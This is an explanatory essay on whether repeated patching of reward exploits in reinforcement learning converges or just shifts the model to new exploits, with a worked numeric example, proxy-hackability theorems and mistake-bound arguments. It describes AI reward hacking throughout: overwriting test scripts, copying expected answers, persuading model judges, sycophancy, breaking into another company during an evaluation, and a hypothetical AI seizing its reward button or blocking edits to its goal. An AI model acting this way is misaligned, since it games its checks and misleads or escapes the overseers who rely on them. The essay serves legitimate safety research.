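# Does Repeated Patching of Reward Exploits Converge or Only Displace Optimization?

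## Reward exploits, patches and what it would mean for patching to converge

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers have used it to build programs that play Go and control robots, and they now use it to turn language models into chat assistants and coding agents. The system in training is called the policy because what matters is how it chooses an output or action in each situation. Sometimes a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Each such way is called an exploit, and the behaviour is usually called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

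When designers notice an exploit, they normally patch it and continue training. Researchers disagree about what happens when designers do this repeatedly. Some think training only shifts to the next-best exploit, while others think a real training environment has a limited number of exploits, so patching can eventually remove them all.

### What training strengthens

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for chat models. The developers give the model a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate each response, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The update depends only on the rating, not on how the response got it.

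Agents act over many steps and need an environment to act in. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the set of actions open to the model plus the files, programs or simulated website that those actions affect. A task adds a prompt and a grader that scores the result. Even a small experiment involves many attempts. Each main run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) took 300 training steps, with 32 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem, for a total of 76,800 attempts.

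The algorithm in that experiment learns by comparing eight attempts at the same problem, so the policy learns nothing when all eight get the same score. On a hard problem, seven honest attempts might fail while the eighth cheats and passes. The update then pushes the policy towards the cheat, because it scored higher than the other attempts.

A model can earn a high reward by cheating because designers can rarely compute their intended objective, such as a correct program or a helpful answer, and so they reward a proxy instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true worth of an output y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy reward that training maximizes. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from r\*. An exploit is an output for which r̃ is high and r\* is low.

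*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers rewarded an agent with the in-game score, assuming it would track finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It did not need to finish the race to score, on average, 20 percent higher than human players.

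Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap directly in language models. They distinguished whether an answer was correct, whether a human evaluator working under a time limit approved it, and the automatic reward used in training. For programming tasks, the automatic reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. Human approval was 6.0% to 14.3% higher after training across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

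### Exploits and their repairs

A verifier is a program or a model that checks an output and assigns the reward. When the verifier is a program, the flaw can be as simple as a missing check. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which presents a collection of training tasks for agents that operate a computer, describes such a flaw in an early prototype. One checker added 0.3 to the score if a spreadsheet existed at a certain location but never opened the file, so an agent could get the credit by creating an empty file there. The developers now scan every checker and reject any that scores a file's existence alone.

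When the verifier is a language model acting as judge, a policy can earn reward by confusing it. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training runs in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages, and the judge wrongly passed them. Adding one general check on message style stopped this.

Human raters have blind spots too. In a robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues include, people watched video clips and chose the one in which a claw came closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. People cannot score every attempt in a long training run, so developers commonly fit a reward model to a sample of human judgements and use its predictions of output quality as the reward. The reward model inherits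 the raters' errors.

The repair in each of these cases is a patch, meaning a change to the reward, the verifier, the rules or the environment that stops a known exploit. Patches to coding environments are often mundane. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several from its training runs, including grading in a separate environment, removing later code changes that could reveal the solution, and giving zero reward to submissions that a model judge classed as successful hacks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents could copy the expected outputs of a public test suite into their code, so the graders also run altered versions of the tests, whose answers the agents have never seen.

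A round of patching consists of training a model, finding the exploits it uses, fixing them and resuming training. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes one such process. After each stretch of training, the team samples the policy's recent attempts at software tasks, favouring those that passed the tests or set off an existing alarm. A reviewing agent inspects them for new shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix online. Recurring shortcuts go onto a list of patterns, and attempts that match the list earn less reward in the next stretch of training. Developers can also look for exploits before training. *Multi-step SWE* attacked its own verifiers with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding verifiers a stream of test inputs to expose defects early. One founder of a firm that builds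 environments told Barber and Denain that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy writes programs and receives a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts the program and 0 if not, so the expected reward of any strategy is the share of its attempts that pass. Honest programming passes 70% of the time. The policy can also use four exploits. Exploit A copies the visible tests' expected answers into the program and passes 98% of the time. Exploit B overwrites the test script and passes 95% of the time, and exploit C takes the official solution from the project's history and passes 80%. Exploit D submits an unfinished program with an explanation meant to persuade a model judge, and passes only 55% of the time.

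| Situation | Honest work | A | B | C | D | Pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | A |
| After patching A | 0.70 | closed | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | B |
| After patching B | 0.70 | closed | closed | 0.80 | 0.55 | C |
| After patching C | 0.70 | closed | closed | closed | 0.55 | Honest work |
| More capable policy | 0.70 | closed | closed | closed | 0.85 | D |
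| Harder task | 0.30 | closed | closed | closed | 0.55 | D |

Three patches are enough here. Exploit D is still open, but a policy that tries it earns less than it would by programming honestly. Patching therefore does not have to remove every exploit. It only has to bring p, the payoff of the best open exploit that the policy can find, below h, the payoff of honest programming. The policy earns more by exploiting as long as p is greater than h.

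If a more capable policy replaces this one and writes more convincing explanations, so that D yields 0.85, exploitation returns even though the environment has not changed. A more capable policy would normally program better too, and D would stay unattractive if the reward for honest work rose above 0.85. The example holds that reward at 0.70 to isolate one effect, but in a real system the outcome depends on which reward grows faster.

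In the last row, the policy is the same but the task is harder. Honest work now earns 0.30, so D, which still earns 0.55, becomes the best choice. A harder task also lets lower-reward exploits beat honest work. A fifth exploit earning 0.40 would have been irrelevant before, but now it would beat honest work.

Experiments with already trained models fit this last case. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in puzzle games and raised the difficulty in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Across most models and games, the share of attempts that used a planted exploit rose with each step. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that more models tend to attempt cheating on coding tasks at the edge of what models can solve, and in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) the exploit rate rises sharply once a task chains five steps together.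 These tests show what models do when honest work gets difficult, but they did not train the models, so they are weaker evidence than seeing exploits return in a patched environment during training.

### Four outcomes

The example reaches exhaustion after its third patch, when no exploit that the policy can find still earns more reward than honest work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports a similar result for four carefully designed benchmarks for AI agents, where the hack rate fell with each round of attack and patching. Other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, were still easy to exploit after a first round of patching, and the paper attributes the difference to how secure the original designs were. The attacker was an auditing tool, so the result is better evidence about the environments than about a policy under training.

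With endless displacement, each patch leads the policy to another exploit that still earns more reward than honest work. This would happen in the example if the patch for C introduced a new rule with a loophole worth 0.75, the patch for that loophole introduced another, and so on. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game in which one team learned to run away forever across an unbounded playing field. The designers added walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later the agents learned to push ramps out through the walls and to "surf" on boxes by exploiting a quirk in the physics simulator.

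Displacement and exhaustion can look alike in the early rounds. In the table, closing A leads to B and closing B leads to C, so displacement occurs twice before exhaustion. A single report that a policy found a new exploit after a patch is therefore weak evidence of which outcome will follow. The advantage of the best exploit over honest work is more informative. In the table, it runs 0.28, 0.25, 0.10 and then minus 0.15. If that advantage shrinks from round to round, patching is making progress.

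Cycling requires patches that lose their effect. Suppose the developers discourage A by training a reward model on examples of A with low scores. The policy stops using A. Some rounds later, they refit the reward model only on recent outputs, none of which contains A, and the penalty fades. A's reward returns to 0.98, and the policy starts using A again. A fix in the verifier's code, by contrast, stays in effect unless someone removes it.

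Exploitation can also settle at a low, steady rate, and averages tend to hide why. An honest payoff of 0.70 may consist of 0.73 on nineteen tasks in twenty and 0.10 on the twentieth. Exploit D, at 0.55, has a lower payoff than honest work on the nineteen and a higher one on the twentieth, so a policy that can tell the tasks apart will cheat about 5% of the time indefinitely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tightening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success about the same (83.2% against 82.8%). The comparison did not cover whether the lower rate, reached after one set of repairs, would hold through further training.

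### Converging relative to what

Patching converges, in the sense the worked example suggests, when a finite number of patches produces exhaustion. This claim is meaningful only for a fixed environment, policy strength and search budget (the number of attempts in which the policy can come across an exploit). In the last two rows of the table, the policy's strength and the task's difficulty change, and either change is enough to undo the result.

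The search budget matters as much. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, one run began with an unseeded policy, with no exploit behaviour planted beforehand. Only 5 of its 76,800 attempts fell into any tracked exploit family, and exploitation never became common. Training cannot strengthen behaviour that the policy hardly ever tries, so a longer run, or a policy that tries more varied things, might have got a different result against the same judge. Roth and colleagues saw the same dependence within single sessions, where models often played several games before they found the planted exploit and, once they had used it, almost always used it again.

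There is a theoretical reason to state the conditions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant proxy is useless for training. Over a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. So no patched reward that is still useful for training is unhackable over all stochastic policies, though it may be unhackable over the policies that training can actually reach.

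The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty reward function step by step, using judgements about which behaviour is better. Under the theorem's assumptions, once a further correction no longer changes the best policy for the corrected reward, that policy does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. The guarantee is only relative to that reference policy. It also applies to the best policy for each reward, which real training only approximates, so a training run that merely stalls does not meet the theorem's condition.

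Even under fixed conditions, developers observe only the exploits they detect, so the rate of detected exploits can fall without an equal fall in the rate of all exploits. *The Verification Horizon* reports that 28.57% of attempts on three coding benchmarks passed the tests through a listed shortcut without the pattern list, compared with 0.56% with it. But an attempt counts as a hack there only if it sets off the monitor that the policy trained against, so a shortcut missing from the list would count as a clean success. The fall is large enough that much of the cheating probably stopped. The "clean" pass rate also rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, though some of that rise could be unlisted cheating.

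There is evidence that exploits can become harder to see as patches accumulate. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates societies that close loopholes in their rules. After up to 100 rounds, many low-scoring outputs still used the old exploit's mechanism in a subtler form. Sometimes developers don't measure an exploit at all, so they can't tell whether it is declining. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes this happened partly because it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update did well on standard evaluations, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days.

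A better measure needs a standard that is independent of the verifier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* counts an output as exploitation only if it belongs to a tracked exploit family, the judge accepts it, and it is wrong by a known correct answer. This works for mathematics problems with answer keys but is much harder for open-ended work, where developers usually use a judge because there is no answer key. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling hacking rates from different set-ups and recommends reporting the number of independent runs, the rule for identifying exploits, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

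## The view that patching only moves the optimization elsewhere

Some people expect patching to displace optimization endlessly because a patch lowers the score of one option and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, adds that the policy will often turn next to something very close to the option the designers have just ruled out.

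### A penalty and the option just outside it

Suppose X is the highest-scoring option. The designers dislike X, so they add a penalty, P, which they believe covers X and everything like it. But P has a boundary, and it doesn't change the reasons X scored highest. An option X′ just outside that boundary scores well for most of the same reasons, so it is a strong candidate for the new maximum.

Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, and it can now consider giving people heroin, which scores very well. They notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin. The AI becomes slightly more capable, and its best plan is now to give people cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the official schedules, and the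 best plan becomes inventing a drug that is on no schedule. They write a broader rule against the AI forcibly giving anyone a psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to do it, and after that to pay people to do it. Once the programmers have ruled out involuntary drugging altogether, it plans an advertising campaign for heroin.

The programmers penalize that as well, and the AI goes back to the garbage. All seems well until the AI is capable enough to stop anyone from editing its goal. By then it has a new option: altering people's brains so that they flood themselves with their own opiates, and looking after the twitching bodies.

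In round i, the AI's goal is a utility function Uᵢ, and people object to its best attainable option, Xᵢ. They add a penalty Pᵢ to get Uᵢ₊₁. The AI's behaviour now looks acceptable, so the patch seems to have worked. When the set of options next expands, the best option under Uᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ by about as much as Pᵢ requires. A period of acceptable behaviour after each patch is therefore part of the pattern. The worked example is similar, in that three patches had produced exhaustion before a more capable policy brought exploit D back.

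The conclusion depends on several premises. First, the search must be able to reach the alternatives. Arbital's version requires a system that picks actions by their consequences, or any other search that tends to land on a similar X′ when designers block X. Second, the flawed goal must survive the patch, so that X′ is attractive for the same reason X was. Third, the patch must fail to separate the good options from the bad ones. A patch could separate them in tic-tac-toe, because designers who forbid the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none of them plays like the centre. Nobody can check every chemical that way. The story also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the programmers see each failure before it does harm.

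### Why the next behaviour should resemble the last

A shorter version of the argument does not assume that the AI becomes more intelligent. An AI maximizes a reward R and does something, Bᵢ, that its designers dislike. They respond with a patch Pᵢ, either by constraining the maximization or by changing R. Bᵢ was presumably worth a lot under R, or the AI would not have done it. Similar behaviours are likely to be worth a lot too, and the patch misses most of them. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. The designers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. These patches are extremely narrow, and a system that could infer the general rule from a list of them would avoid this problem. That possibility is important to the opposing view.

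The argument relies on reward varying smoothly, so that similar behaviours earn similar amounts, and they often do. For example, a program that copies expected answers from a test file does much the same thing as one that copies them from a leftover log, and both pass. But sometimes a whole family of exploits depends on a single fact about the environment. If every way of overwriting the test script needs write access to one folder, removing that access blocks them all.

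Douglas Lenat reported an old case in which patching made things worse. His program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. The rules allowed this, though players had only done it in desperation. From 1982 the tournament's directors made the exchange slower. By Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, and in one of them a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. This is a single anecdote from the program's creator. It supports displacement in a slightly different way from the vases, because the new rules themselves made the self-sinking ship worthwhile, and that exploit was not a close variant of the warship tender.

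### Too many directions, growing pressure, limited information

By 2026 the argument was being made again, this time about reinforcement learning in language models. In this version, honest work is a local optimum. Small changes to an honest policy's behaviour gain little, but some way of cheating further off earns more. Pretraining on human text and fine-tuning on good demonstrations place the policy near the honest optimum, and each patch then adds a barrier between the policy and some way of cheating.

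One difficulty with patching is that the number of possible behaviours grows very quickly with the length of the task. An agent with ten choices at each step can act in 100,000 different ways over five steps and 10⁵⁰ over fifty. These totals are not counts of exploits, since most of the behaviours are useless and a single patch can block an enormous number of them. Still, designers can only guard against exploits they have thought of, and the longer the task, the smaller the share of possible behaviours they will have considered.

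For one kind of flaw, a simulated environment that differs slightly from reality, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a limit that depends on how many steps the policy plans over. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the probabilities of what happens next are wrong by at most δ, and the policy effectively plans over H steps. The simulation and reality can then rank two policies in opposite orders, but the gap between the policies cannot exceed H²δ in both the simulation and reality. If δ is 0.001, the limit is 0.1 over ten steps, or 1% of the largest possible total reward, and 10 over a hundred steps, or 10% of the largest total. The actual gap may be much smaller.

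Another difficulty is that people find and close exploits at human speed, while the policy's search grows with the compute budget and the model's ability. The natural answer is to automate the defence by training the reward model against the policy, so that machines do the work on both sides. People who expect displacement in the long run can accept that this would help for some time.

Even with equal compute, the policy can get new information more easily than the reward model can. The policy receives a score for every attempt, and it can make as many attempts as the budget allows. The reward model learns what people want from a limited set of labelled examples, and it cannot produce reliable new labels by itself. When the policy does something ambiguous, a person has to decide whether it counts as cheating, and sometimes there is no good answer. The policy can therefore keep collecting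 information about the reward model's mistakes long after new human judgements have slowed down. The reply is that one human label may teach far more than one score, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If that advantage is large enough, the defence can hold, but the argument from information can't be used to estimate its size.

The argument also doesn't establish when patching would fail. Even if patching must fail under unlimited optimization, that limit may be very far away, and much current cheating has simpler causes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, it was obvious that breaking into another company was wrong, but the grader didn't account for it. Some available fixes raise the reward for honest work instead of blocking exploits. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so almost any exploit scores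 higher. If an agent can earn credit for correctly reporting that a necessary file is missing, it has an honest way to score. These fixes don't make a reward unhackable, but they can make cheating less worthwhile than doing the task.

### What the theorem on unhackable proxies proves

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable proxies comes closest to proving that patching can never finish. A proxy reward is hackable relative to the true reward when some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

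Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and 2. The worse plan gets the higher proxy reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If a patch makes the proxy reward the bedroom too, a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward among the eight fixed plans, one for each set of rooms. The patch has worked, even though the proxy still gives no reward for the kitchen.

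It stops working once the robot may act at random.

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen only | 0 | 1 |
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic half the time, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the third raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and cuts the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over any set of policies containing an open region, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or if the true reward is itself constant. An open region is one with room to vary the policy slightly in every direction.

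At some policy, let a be the direction of change that raises the proxy reward fastest and b the direction that raises the true reward fastest, each with length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step along a − b changes the proxy reward in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true reward in proportion to cos θ − 1, so the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls unless a and b are the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases its version of the theorem on this idea. If some direction anywhere in the region raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, then the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such direction exists, they rank every pair the same way.

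Training, however, steps roughly along a rather than a − b. Such a step changes the true reward in proportion to cos θ, which is positive for any angle below 90 degrees. At 30 degrees the true reward still grows at about 87% of the fastest possible rate. The theorem holds at every point of such a run, even while the true reward is rising. The angle can widen later, when legitimate improvements run out and the remaining gains in proxy reward come from exploits. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both rewards rose together before the true one suddenly collapsed, and a study that deliberately built flawed proxies and found hacking in five of nine settings. They caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

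Narrowing the set of policies does not help much. The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies that come close to the best proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, adds that it also holds for policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy, as when training starts from a pretrained model. The theorem does not hold for finite sets of policies. According to the summary, this is because slightly adjusting the true reward until two policies tie gives a different proxy that never contradicts it, but a proxy that close to the true reward is no easier to write down than the true reward itself.

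The finite exception also needs a condition that the original statement left out. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. If they do, any two rewards order the policies either the same way or in reverse, unless at least one of the rewards is constant across them. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, so a set of two policies never meets the condition.

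The theorem therefore applies to the hundredth repaired reward as it did to the first, unless a repair makes the reward rank policies exactly as the designers would. Patching could still exhaust the exploits, because a harmful direction can exist without leading to any policy that earns more reward than doing the task as intended.

Less strict definitions address that question more directly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes ignoring disagreements smaller than a tolerance ε, because small, rare ones are unlikely to matter for safety. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the view that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified in practice. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions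 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts the same definition. Suppose the reference policy is a robot that each day either cleans one random room or does nothing. The robot that maximizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least two rooms, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition.

### Objections to the premises

In the comments under Arbital's article, one reader objects to the premise that the flawed goal stays in place. The reader argues that building a system to maximize something, minus a list of exceptions, "looks totally doomed", so sensible people will not build it and the article's argument has little bearing on the systems they will build. According to a reply in the same thread, the disagreement is really over whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich set of options, and even an agent designed to seek people's approval probably will, once someone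 works out the details of its design.

Current practice partly supports each side. The pattern list in *The Verification Horizon* is a goal with a list of exceptions. The premise describes this patch much better than it describes grading in a separate environment, which brings the score closer to what the designers originally wanted.

Whether a patch can separate good options from bad depends partly on how well people can describe the difference. Arbital notes that "poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary, and people forget this complexity when they use the word. The same is true of an instruction such as "make people happy, but not in a weird way". Arbital therefore expects labelled examples to leave gaps, and recommends restricting an AI to strategies people have approved instead of listing the forbidden ones.

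The objection is that language models already understand words like "cheating" fairly well, so a penalty may also discourage hacks unlike those that triggered it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in coding models, provides some evidence for this. Researchers subtracted a flat penalty whenever they detected a hack in training. As they raised the penalty for one model, its hacking rate on two other sets of coding problems fell from 0.38 to 0.15 and from 0.14 to 0.03. A model that had only learned to evade the penalty would probably not have improved on unfamiliar problems. But hacking did not reach zero, and the detector is itself an imperfect proxy for cheating, so it may miss some hacks.

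Assuming that designers see each failure in time favors the optimist, because patching fails sooner if they don't. OpenAI's release of a flattering GPT-4o update is a mild example of a failure that wasn't caught in time. A defender of patching can reply that most exploits turn up during training, when developers can discard the run and start again, so seeing a failure late costs little besides money. That reply holds as long as developers can still inspect and change the model. Arbital says the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and let them edit its goal, but advises against relying on that.

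The most serious doubt about this view is that a trained policy does not search as thoroughly as an ideal maximizer, which compares every option and takes the best. The policy can miss a high-reward exploit because it hardly ever tries it, as the unseeded run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* suggests. If the policy would try a certain exploit once in a million attempts, there is about a 7% chance that the exploit appears at all in a run of that length (76,800 attempts). Selecting for a quantity also doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but few people plan their lives around it.

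Defenders of the argument reply that it requires only a search that keeps finding things the reward favours, not an ideal maximizer. Where completing the task and earning the reward require different behaviour, a policy that optimizes for the reward will outscore one that optimizes for the task, and training will tend to select it. More optimization pressure also makes rare exploits more likely to be found. With a hundred times as many attempts, the one-in-a-million exploit is almost certain to appear (over 99.9%). A pretrained model also starts with knowledge of how tests, graders and file permissions work, because its training data includes a great deal about them.

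A further experiment in *Countdown-Code* gives both sides some support. The researchers removed every example of hacking from the fine-tuning data, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward levelled off at about 0.78. The starting point would make no difference to an ideal maximizer, because the same reward has the same maximum. Here it accounted for nearly all the difference in hacking, which counts against applying Arbital's argument directly to trained policies. But the experiment covers only one testbed and one amount of training, and its result also implies that a policy whose earlier training included some hacking is much more prone to it.

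That last point suggests that the argument may describe trained policies better than ideal ones in one respect, which is that successive exploits resemble each other. An ideal maximizer would switch to the next-best option however different it was. In a trained policy, the same weights produce many related behaviours, so rewarding one exploit can make similar ones more likely. Arbital's example is a weak early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its designers forbid that, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same strange reasons, even though its goal of winning is exact. If trained policies behave like this, the timing of a patch matters a great deal, because a loophole closed before the policy learns to use it will not have made similar exploits more likely.

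## The view that patching can exhaust the exploits

People who expect patching to succeed accept much of Arbital's account, including that a thorough search will often find another loophole after a patch. But they doubt that the next loophole will always yield as much reward as the last. Once exploits yield less reward than doing the task as intended, training no longer favors them.

### Making cheating pay less than the task

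The case for displacement often takes the form of a game between two people. One proposes a goal for an AI, and the other finds a disastrous way to satisfy it. The proposer adds a constraint, the critic finds a way around it, and after a few rounds both conclude that the exercise is hopeless. That conclusion assumes that the critic's later plans would work about as well as the first. If the first plan would succeed 99% of the time, the next 90%, and the one after that 80%, adding constraints is more like debugging, and the proposer should keep going.

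Suppose an environment contains a fixed set of exploits and the policy always uses the one with the highest reward. Each patch removes that exploit, so the highest reward among the remaining exploits can only fall or stay level. Patching succeeds if that reward drops below the reward for honest work before the designers give up. This reasoning fails if a patch creates new exploits, as the rule changes did in Eurisko's wargame, or if the policy improves at using existing exploits faster than it improves at the task.

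Designers can also lower an exploit's expected payoff without closing it. Suppose an exploit works with probability q, earning 1 when it works and receiving a penalty of c when it fails, while honest work earns h. The exploit's expected payoff is q − c(1 − q), which is greater than h only if q is greater than (h + c)/(1 + c). If h is 0.70, the exploit has to work more than 70% of the time with no penalty, and more than 85% of the time with a penalty of 1.

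Several imperfect checks can do the same job. An exploit with a 60% chance of getting past each of three checks gets past all three about 22% of the time, if the checks fail independently. But three copies of one language model reading the same persuasive explanation would probably fail together, so the exploit would still work nearly 60% of the time.

Capping the reward also helps. The CoastRunners agent had a reason to keep circling its lagoon because every lap earned more reward. If the reward had been capped at the score of a good finished race, circling would have earned no more than finishing. But the two would then be tied, and training would favour whichever behaviour reached the cap more reliably. Time limits work similarly, because an agent with enough time for the task may not have enough for an elaborate exploit.

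The main objection is that tight limits also make the system less useful. An agent that can only plan a minute ahead won't carry out a month-long fraud or a month-long project. Loose limits still rule out the most extreme plans without making the system much less useful, but they do less to prevent ordinary cheating, which usually takes no longer than the task itself.

### One repair for many exploits

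An environment may have far fewer flaws than ways to exploit them. For example, there may be many ways to overwrite a test script that all need write access to one folder, so removing that access would block them all. If 1,000 exploits relied on only 12 such flaws, 12 repairs would block all 1,000.

*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* recommends limiting what the model can do, for example by not letting it edit test cases. It also recommends making thorough checks for reward hacking cheaper, so that developers could find "generalizing patches to flaws in environments" and would have less need to train the policy against detectors that it might learn to evade.

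Software security offers a precedent. C++ programs manage memory largely by hand, and mistakes in doing so are a common source of flaws that attackers can use. The newer language Rust prevents many of those mistakes by design. *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, says that Rust addresses only certain classes of flaw, though very common ones, and that Mozilla can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code. So a fix for a whole class of flaws can exist but take too much work to apply everywhere.

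Some classes of exploit have no obvious structural repair. In Exploit D of the worked example, the policy persuades a model judge to pass an unfinished program. Designers could close off that route by showing the judge only the code, without the policy's explanation. They can't do this when the output is an essay, because the judge has to assess the persuasive text itself. The argument from classes is therefore much stronger for flaws in what the policy can access than for flaws in how a judge reaches its verdict.

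### Patches that teach a general rule

The cleaning robot treated each patch as a complete rule, so after its designers protected the white vases, it broke a blue one. The designers could instead treat their patches as training examples and have the robot infer what the examples have in common. The robot already has to make some inferences, since even a rule about white vases must cover them in every room and in any light. With enough varied examples, a system might infer restrictions that nobody wrote down, including ones unrelated to vases.

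Whether the learner infers the right rule depends on which rule fits the examples most simply. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a learner that prefers simple explanations would get this case right. But suppose people give the reward by pressing a button. "Reward comes from the button" is also simple and fits all the data, and a learner that inferred this rule would have a reason to take control of the button.

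In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, penalizing detected hacks also reduced hacking on unfamiliar problems, which fits the hopeful case. But there is evidence that cheating generalizes too. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments with exploitable flaws. The models learned to hack the reward, and did so even in environments structurally different from those they had trained on. A patch applied after a policy has learned this has to overcome a general tendency to cheat as well as the specific exploit.

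A learned patch also leaves the flaw in place. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests of two fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit that did not appear in their training. When explicitly asked to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A learned patch mostly affects how often a model uses exploits, not its ability to find them. The environment still rewards the exploit, so later training can make it common again.

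### A limit on the number of mistakes

A fourth argument comes from online learning, the theory of learners that make one decision at a time and find out after each whether it was right. Under certain conditions, this theory puts a fixed limit on how many times a reward can be wrong.

Suppose the designers can list N candidate objectives, each a rule that classifies any output as acceptable or unacceptable. One of them is the intended objective, but the designers don't know which. To find it, the halving algorithm has every remaining candidate vote on each output the policy produces, and the reward follows the majority. The designers then learn the correct verdict and discard every candidate that voted the other way.

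Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates voted wrongly and are discarded. After m mistakes, at most N/2ᵐ candidates remain. The true objective always votes correctly and is never discarded, so at least one candidate remains. Therefore N/2ᵐ is at least 1, and m is at most log₂ N.

For example, suppose the designers are unsure about ten kinds of action, such as editing tests, reading the project's history or searching the web for a published fix. Each is either legitimate or cheating, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rulebooks. Half of these allow editing tests, so the first time the policy edits a test, the correct verdict rules out 512 rulebooks, whether or not the reward judged the edit correctly. The reward can make at most one mistake for each kind of action, or ten in total.

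Suppose that the designers choose one rulebook, use it until it fails, and then discard only that one. They may fail 1,023 times before they reach the right one. The programmers in Arbital's story work similarly, since each penalty rules out little more than the plan they have just seen. With about a million candidates (2²⁰), the difference is between 20 mistakes and more than a million.

The limit doesn't depend on how capable the policy is, because the proof holds for any sequence of outputs, including the one a very capable policy would choose to cause as many mistakes as possible. This is a serious reply to the claim that growing optimization pressure must eventually defeat patching. But the proof relies on conditions that optimization pressure can undermine.

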